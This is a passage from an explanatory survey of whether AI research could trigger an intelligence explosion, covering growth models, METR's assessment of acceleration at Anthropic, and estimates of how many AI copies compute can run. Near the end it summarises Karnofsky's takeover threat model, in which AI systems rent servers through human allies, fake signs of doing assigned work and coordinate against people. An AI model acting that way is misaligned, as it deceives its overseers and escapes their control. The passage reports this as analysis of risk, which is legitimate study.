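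AI could raise the ceiling by learning to do more of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this from running more copies of the AI. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology increases the AI research that a given amount of compute can do by η% (eta), and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% (mu). More copies speed up only the tasks that AI can already do, so on their own they run into the ceiling. If greater capability cuts the human share from 10% to 5%, for example, the maximum gain rises from 10 times to 20. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so an explosion it predicts could still fail for lack of chips.

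*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers automation that spreads beyond software. Advances in one field of research help others, as when better software speeds up chip design and better chips then run more AI researchers. AI also increases economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this condition, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but could sustain an acceleration alongside an economic loop with a strength of 0.4.

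In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This fits the arithmetic above, since a tenfold ceiling lasts only as long as the human share stays at 10%. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the speed of automation, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress. An explosion that involves hardware is also limited by the time it takes to build factories and data centres.

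### Steps that take calendar time

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, a company could produce at most four generations a year, even with millions of brilliant AI researchers. Ord expects a minimum loop time like this to keep growth from becoming infinite.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A reduction that large would shorten a three-month run to about three hours. So far, though, companies have used efficiency gains to build better models, while also increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year.

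During an explosion, a company would have to divide each efficiency gain between shortening the next training run and training a more capable model. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient in each generation, and the company splits the gain evenly. A 12-week run would be followed by runs of about 8.5, 6 and 4 weeks, and the models would still improve each time. On these assumptions, training time would slow the explosion but not stop it. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps would limit progress, and that it is unclear how far the workarounds can go.

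Some research also has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, so a second team can't start the next one early. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article calls this implausible for the huge workforces that automation would create, but says automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion. AI that thinks faster than people would get through the reasoning between experiments sooner, but would still have to wait for the experiments.

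### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam brings several of these limits together. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces the case to four premises:

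1. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
2. Returns diminish, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less.
3. Faster progress therefore needs exponentially more compute and money.
4. AI progress has not yet accelerated.

The first premise describes the present, and the limit that unautomated tasks place on research speed can rise quickly. If AI does half of the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, but it goes ten times as fast once AI does 90%. A small gain today could therefore be followed soon by a large one. Smith quotes Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. This comparison may be too optimistic, because longer research projects give less frequent feedback than mathematical proofs do.

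There is good evidence that returns diminish. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. But diminishing returns by themselves prevent an explosion only if r is 1 or lower, and existing estimates don't establish that it is.

The premise that progress needs exponentially more resources is much stronger for compute than for labour. AI could supply the extra labour itself, but if σ (how easily labour can substitute for compute) is near zero, no number of AI researchers can replace the missing chips. Naam's argument is therefore probably strongest for compute, though it then depends on the same uncertain question of how large useful experiments need to be.

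Naam's estimated shortfall is also larger than the one in the model Naam cites, by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, each point of AI capability would need to raise researchers' productivity by 15% but actually raises it by 9%, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. With the same 15% threshold, Naam's shortfall would mean an actual gain of 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained, researchers would have become about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. The smaller gain isn't implausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

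Newer evidence has weakened the fourth premise. In November 2026, six weeks after Naam's article, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Smith cautions that the assessment relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, and METR's estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times. A doubled pace at one company doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. But researchers who were only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive would struggle to double the pace, especially if chips limit them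 too, so a shortfall of 5 to 10 times is harder to defend now than it was in September.

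## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether the feedback loop has started. They know how their unreleased models score, how much compute they use and how their researchers spend their time. Outsiders usually have to trust what the companies report, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of this evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

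METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration AI had caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not try the unreleased models itself.

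The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. With other choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish, and the team was not unanimous. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

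The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. The index also limits every version of the estimate. It consists mostly of well-specified tasks whose answers a computer or language model can grade, and Anthropic's models now score close to full marks on many of them.

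METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's numbers to estimate that, if 80% is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

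Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The removed evidence was apparently not decisive, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could cost it future access, and that one team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

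The public also learned about the acceleration late. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In the confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If so, outsiders found out almost four months later,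 a long delay if AI progress is doubling its pace.

### Other explanations for the steeper trend

With few data points, a lasting increase in the rate of progress can look like a single large jump. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors, and Mowshowitz grants that a jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, because their scores continue along the steeper trend.

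In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replots METR's data and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward also fits well. dprkay's best guess is that the pace has doubled only recently and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. If so, the acceleration for most of the year was smaller than METR estimates, but it was still growing when the data ended.

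A more basic objection is that AI coding agents may not have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by checking whether the best score on its index has started to rise along a steeper line. It found such a break in 2024, around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that this break was mostly OpenAI's. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the same change in training methods, arriving a year later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's.

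This would also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4, since OpenAI's faster pace would already be part of the baseline. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR preferred an explanation that the published text identifies only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

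The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker. The second claim matters more for the feedback loop because acceleration caused by AI could lead to further acceleration, while a new training method or a round of hiring can raise the pace once.

### Cotra's inference from progress to labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in three steps that the factor is about ten.

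**Software.** Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. If each used to double once in some period, their product doubled twice. For the product to double four times in the same period while compute still doubles only once, software has to double three times, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds of the progress, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that training compute stayed on its old trend, which METR is confident it did.

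**Labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so the speed of software progress grows with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute were enough to offset this and keep progress steady. At double the pace, labour has to grow faster than hiring allows, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase is roughly tenfold after several months at that pace, but calls the figure very uncertain.

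Cotra compares the tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That differs from giving every researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the useful work of one person.

The result is sensitive to the first two steps. The table shows how much labour is needed under different assumptions, using Cotra's method and before adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

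| Assumption | Software progress must be | Labour must be |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress doubles because of AI; labour and compute matter equally | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | about 6 to 9 times as great |
| AI makes overall progress only 1.7 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.4 times | about 4 to 6 times |
| AI makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 to 1.6 times | about 2 to 2.6 times |
| Compute has two-thirds of the weight | 2.5 to 3 times | about 16 to 27 times |
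| Labour has two-thirds of the weight | 2.5 to 3 times | about 4 to 5 times |
| Labour is a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5, equal weights) | 2.5 to 3 times | no amount is enough |

The last row is evidence against the more pessimistic views about compute. If extra labour could at most double research effort, AI could not have produced the acceleration that METR describes. Either labour substitutes for compute better than those views assume, or something other than AI caused much of the speed-up. A company could also have moved chips from other uses into experiments. METR's confidence is about training compute, so it doesn't rule this out, and with more compute for experiments, Cotra's argument would require less labour.

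If AI has been driving the acceleration for only a short time, it has had less time to use up the easy improvements. The third step would then fail or have a smaller effect, and the figure would stay closer to the range in the second step.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally. But the staff figure is weak evidence because it comes from emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose.

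### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Cotra expects by default that researchers will speed up more and more as AI improves. If that acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", according to the article's subtitle.

A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own, shows how the answer can be so short. In the twelve months to October 2026, Anthropic made progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. If the pace doubled each time its models gained that much again, as in Solomonoff's model, the next gain of that size would take six months and the one after that three months. However many gains followed, they would never take more than a year in total after October 2026.

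The extrapolation is naive because it takes one observed doubling, whose size and cause are in dispute, and assumes more will follow unimpeded. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck over the next year but wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the new evidence is strongest for the link in the feedback loop from better models to more research labour. Davidson had not expected two years' worth of progress on the index to add so much labour. The evidence is much weaker for the link from more labour to more research effort, because a doubled pace rules out only the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck. Anthropic's data so far are consistent with compute capping progress at several times today's pace. If the cap were five times the old rate, for example, each year would bring five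 years' worth of progress, with no explosion.

Davidson also argues that, since progress got faster, if AI labour was not the reason, some other input must have grown faster or research must be yielding more than people thought. Higher returns to research would themselves make an intelligence explosion more likely. Davidson concludes that the findings point towards accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

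### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

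The two companies' findings are compatible. Anthropic may have got more out of AI than DeepMind had by October, which would fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined. Each company also uses its own index, so the choice of tests may partly explain why one index shows a steady line and the other a bend. Still, DeepMind's report is a reason not to treat AI-written code as a sign of faster progress, because AI wrote a great deal of DeepMind's code but, by its own account, the company's progress sped up little.

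A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Things may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term in the broad sense that includes weak feedback. AI could also be a major source of progress without speeding it up. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more AI labour just to keep progressing at the same rate. The October report is better evidence about pace because it gave measurements, while the later remark came in an interview.

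### Why 80% AI-written code is not five times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If people still wrote as much code as before, an 80% share for Claude would make the total about five times as large. That increase would not by itself show that research had become five times as fast.

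The share of code written by AI doesn't, on its own, show whether a team is producing more code. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a day and now writes 200 while AI writes 800, the AI share is 80% but the output is the same. The team's researchers have gained only the time they used to spend coding. If that was a fifth of the week, they could complete at most 1.25 times as many projects, because they still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

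In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable maintenance, but that estimate doesn't measure how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model.

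METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. The reasoning is roughly that people who used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and needed the two in fixed proportions, could at most double their code output without wasting some of it. An eightfold increase suggests that they have found useful ways to replace other work with code, such as trying an idea instead of thinking about it for longer.

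Others at METR and some readers disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One commenter on Kwa's post wrote that a company can now test many more product ideas in code and still find good ones about as often as before. In that case, the extra code would save money without speeding up discovery. A researcher quoted by METR described a more useful effect, saying that colleagues now try far more of the experiments they used to skip because programming them took a day or two. How much that helps depends on whether the skipped experiments were any good and whether there are enough chips to run them.

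Data from outside the AI companies show that code review can limit the gains from AI coding agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise by as much. With agents, this was because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic expects the same problem if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and has given part of the job to an automated reviewer. A test on past incidents found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

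### How much research AI does with little supervision

How much research AI can do without step-by-step guidance is a better measure than code. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

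The increase is very large for five months. But AI will probably take over the easiest work first, so the next quarter of the work may be harder to automate than the first. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the present gain must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still direct.

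Anthropic's other tests show the same division between carrying out research and deciding what to do. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The test sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, and AI does best at this kind of work.

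In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

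To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when its researchers had done badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, though it depends on one Claude model grading another.

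### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.

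A time horizon of 12 hours refers to the amount of human work a system can replace, not how long the system works alone. AI usually finishes much sooner, according to a January clarification by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026). The author also warns that people overstate how precise the figures are. A 50% success rate may be enough when a test shows immediately whether the code works, but not when a hidden error could ruin a training run that costs millions.

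Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR relied on a small, biased sample of its researchers' peers. If those peers were unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be wrong by some factor, but the doubling time might still be right as long as that factor was similar for short and long tasks. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for judging research speed, because AI could improve much faster at neat, self-contained problems than at the messy ones researchers usually face.

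METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. It found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Time horizons are therefore least reliable for the models needed to judge whether progress accelerated in 2026.

### Surveys and trials

Companies can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge how much AI helps them.

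The clearest example is METR's randomised trial from 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a better reason than the slowdown to doubt self-reported speedups such as 4 or 12 times.

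Repeating the trial has become difficult. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that its later study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, along with some of the keenest users of AI. The main reason was probably that developers had come to expect more from AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study's estimate of how much AI helps is therefore likely to be too low, and METR expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. As researchers come to depend more on AI, fewer of them will agree to work without it for a study.

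## How one trained model becomes a large workforce

The feedback loop in AI research needs a huge number of AI systems working as researchers, and a company can produce them far faster than it could hire people. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and each one has to start from scratch. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that a company can load onto more chips within hours, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original.

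Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, software improvements at today's pace would multiply the AI research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much, and the human population grows by about 1% a year.

### How many copies a cluster can run

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^12 operations to produce one token, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second:

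2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 operations a second for each copy

10^21 ÷ 10^14 = 10^7 copies

So a cluster of chips delivering 10^21 operations a second can run ten million copies. That takes about a million H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

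The number is so large because training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy. If the company trained the model on this cluster for three months, the same computing could run one copy for 2.5 million years.

The number of copies of a model that can run differs from the number of human workers they can match. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, compares the tokens that OpenAI's models produced, about 19 trillion a day, with the tokens needed for a day of human work. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the output equals the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining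 the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000.

Chan and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate that one company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They divide 10^13 tokens a day by the 500,000 tokens that models used on a day's worth of AI research tasks, which gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They took the method from Epoch AI, so the two estimates aren't independent. They also assume that a future expert-level system will cost no more to run than today's models. If it cost ten times as much, the low end would be 200,000.

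Neither figure means that a company could replace millions of employees now, because Epoch AI counts work only on tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues describe systems that don't exist yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

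### What cuts the number

The estimate of ten million copies assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed and does nothing except run copies. The table removes these assumptions one at a time, and each row includes the reductions from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| All chips run copies at full speed | 10 million |
| Chips achieve 20% of their rated speed | 2 million |
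| Only 44% of the chips run models, and the rest do training and experiments | 880,000 |
| Customers use three-quarters of the running copies | 220,000 |

The 20% is within the 5% to 30% range that Epoch AI considers realistic, and the 44% is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. The customers' share is made up.

How much work the remaining copies can do depends on how much reasoning each task requires. At 50 tokens a second, a copy that needs 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work finishes in about half an hour, while one that needs a million takes about five and a half hours. Because copies also work around the clock, the 220,000 copies would do the work of between 120,000 and 1.2 million people. Even the lower figure is about twelve times the combined workforce of the leading AI companies.

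Long tasks reduce output further, because for every new token the chip has to fetch from memory what the model has already read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens a second the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The total is 20 billion if the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, but only 500 million if it reads 128,000, which is closer to how some agents work. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for 400 million copies in the first case and 10 million in the second.

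Customers may also take a growing share of the chips. The same analysis finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, though it calls its demand estimates highly uncertain. A company that reserves chips for its own AI researchers gives up sales, and those sales are worth more as chips get scarcer. The company might still reserve the chips if it expected faster research to be worth more than the lost revenue.

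### How fast the supply of chips is growing

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

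The number of agents the world can run is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have also improved in other ways that matter for agents, such as memory and the connections between chips.

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, partly because the company took a larger share of the world's chips. Companies can't keep gaining share for long. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. But if two companies that together had 20% of the world's computing power quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip factories and power supplies allowed.

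### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Many other accounts of an AI takeover assume systems far more intelligent than people.

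Karnofsky assumes that an AI system able to do anything a remote worker can do will arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used to train it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so its developer could use the same amount to run about 300 million copies for a year. That workforce would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them.

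No company could do this today. Running 300 million such copies at once would take about 30 million H100s at full speed, or 150 million at 20% of full speed, and the world had only 20 million at the end of 2025. But the gap could close quickly. Epoch AI estimates that one company could run the equivalent of 7 million workers in late 2025. If its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the company could run the equivalent of 5 billion workers, roughly the world's working-age population, in about seven years. If software also became three times as efficient every year, that would take a little over three years. Both calculations assume that the company keeps running models of the same size, but companies have so far used much of their extra computing power to run larger ones.

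Karnofsky answers several objections:

- **AI systems have no bodies.** They could recruit people, operate robots remotely and earn money. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack only through the internet, and thinks people would be right to fear such an enemy.
- **People could switch off the servers.** Karnofsky grants that this would make a takeover harder. But the systems could get human allies to rent servers for them, or fake the signs that they were doing their assigned work.
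- **Many companies and governments would have AI, so they would balance each other.** That doesn't help if the AI systems side with each other against people.
- **There would be warning signs.** Karnofsky expects some, but notes that in revolutions people can go from quiet to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.
- **It might be fine for AI to win, since AI systems may deserve rights too.** Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected those rights, but expects that systems able to defeat everyone would run the world by their own goals, which might include nothing that people value.

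The reply about the balance of power depends most on an assumption. Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. If they instead stayed loyal to rival owners, they would be on different sides, and their total number would be a poor measure of the danger to people. Karnofsky shows that there could be enough AI systems to pose a threat, but leaves open whether they would act together.

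### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Duplicated work also limits what a larger workforce can achieve. Under Forethought's median assumption, a thousand times as many AI researchers would make research only about eight times as fast.

The largest public example of agents working together is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, finishing 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If they all ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second and sent three messages an hour. By Chan and colleagues' measure of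 500,000 tokens a day, the total is about a thousand years of work for one researcher. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is probably hundreds of dollars per agent.

This is good evidence that a company can assemble a workforce of that size within days and get a major result from it, but weaker evidence that the size was what mattered. OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a better version of the model partway through. Its staff also told different groups to try different approaches, and used the company's coding agent, Codex,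 to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

Some of the ideas may also have come from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says rumours prompted its effort but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

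Mathematics also suits large numbers of agents unusually well. Thousands of them can try different ideas at once, and software can check whether a finished proof is correct, so failed attempts waste only computing time. A company can't run a power grid or a hospital by this kind of trial and error, because failures there can harm people.

### When teams do worse than one agent

Agents that share a project need someone to look after the whole project. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. All nine ran on the same model.

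The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the 95% target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

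With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the single agent's software caught 59 percentage points more of the cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. More capable models don't always have larger gaps. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest. But a company can't assume that a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone.

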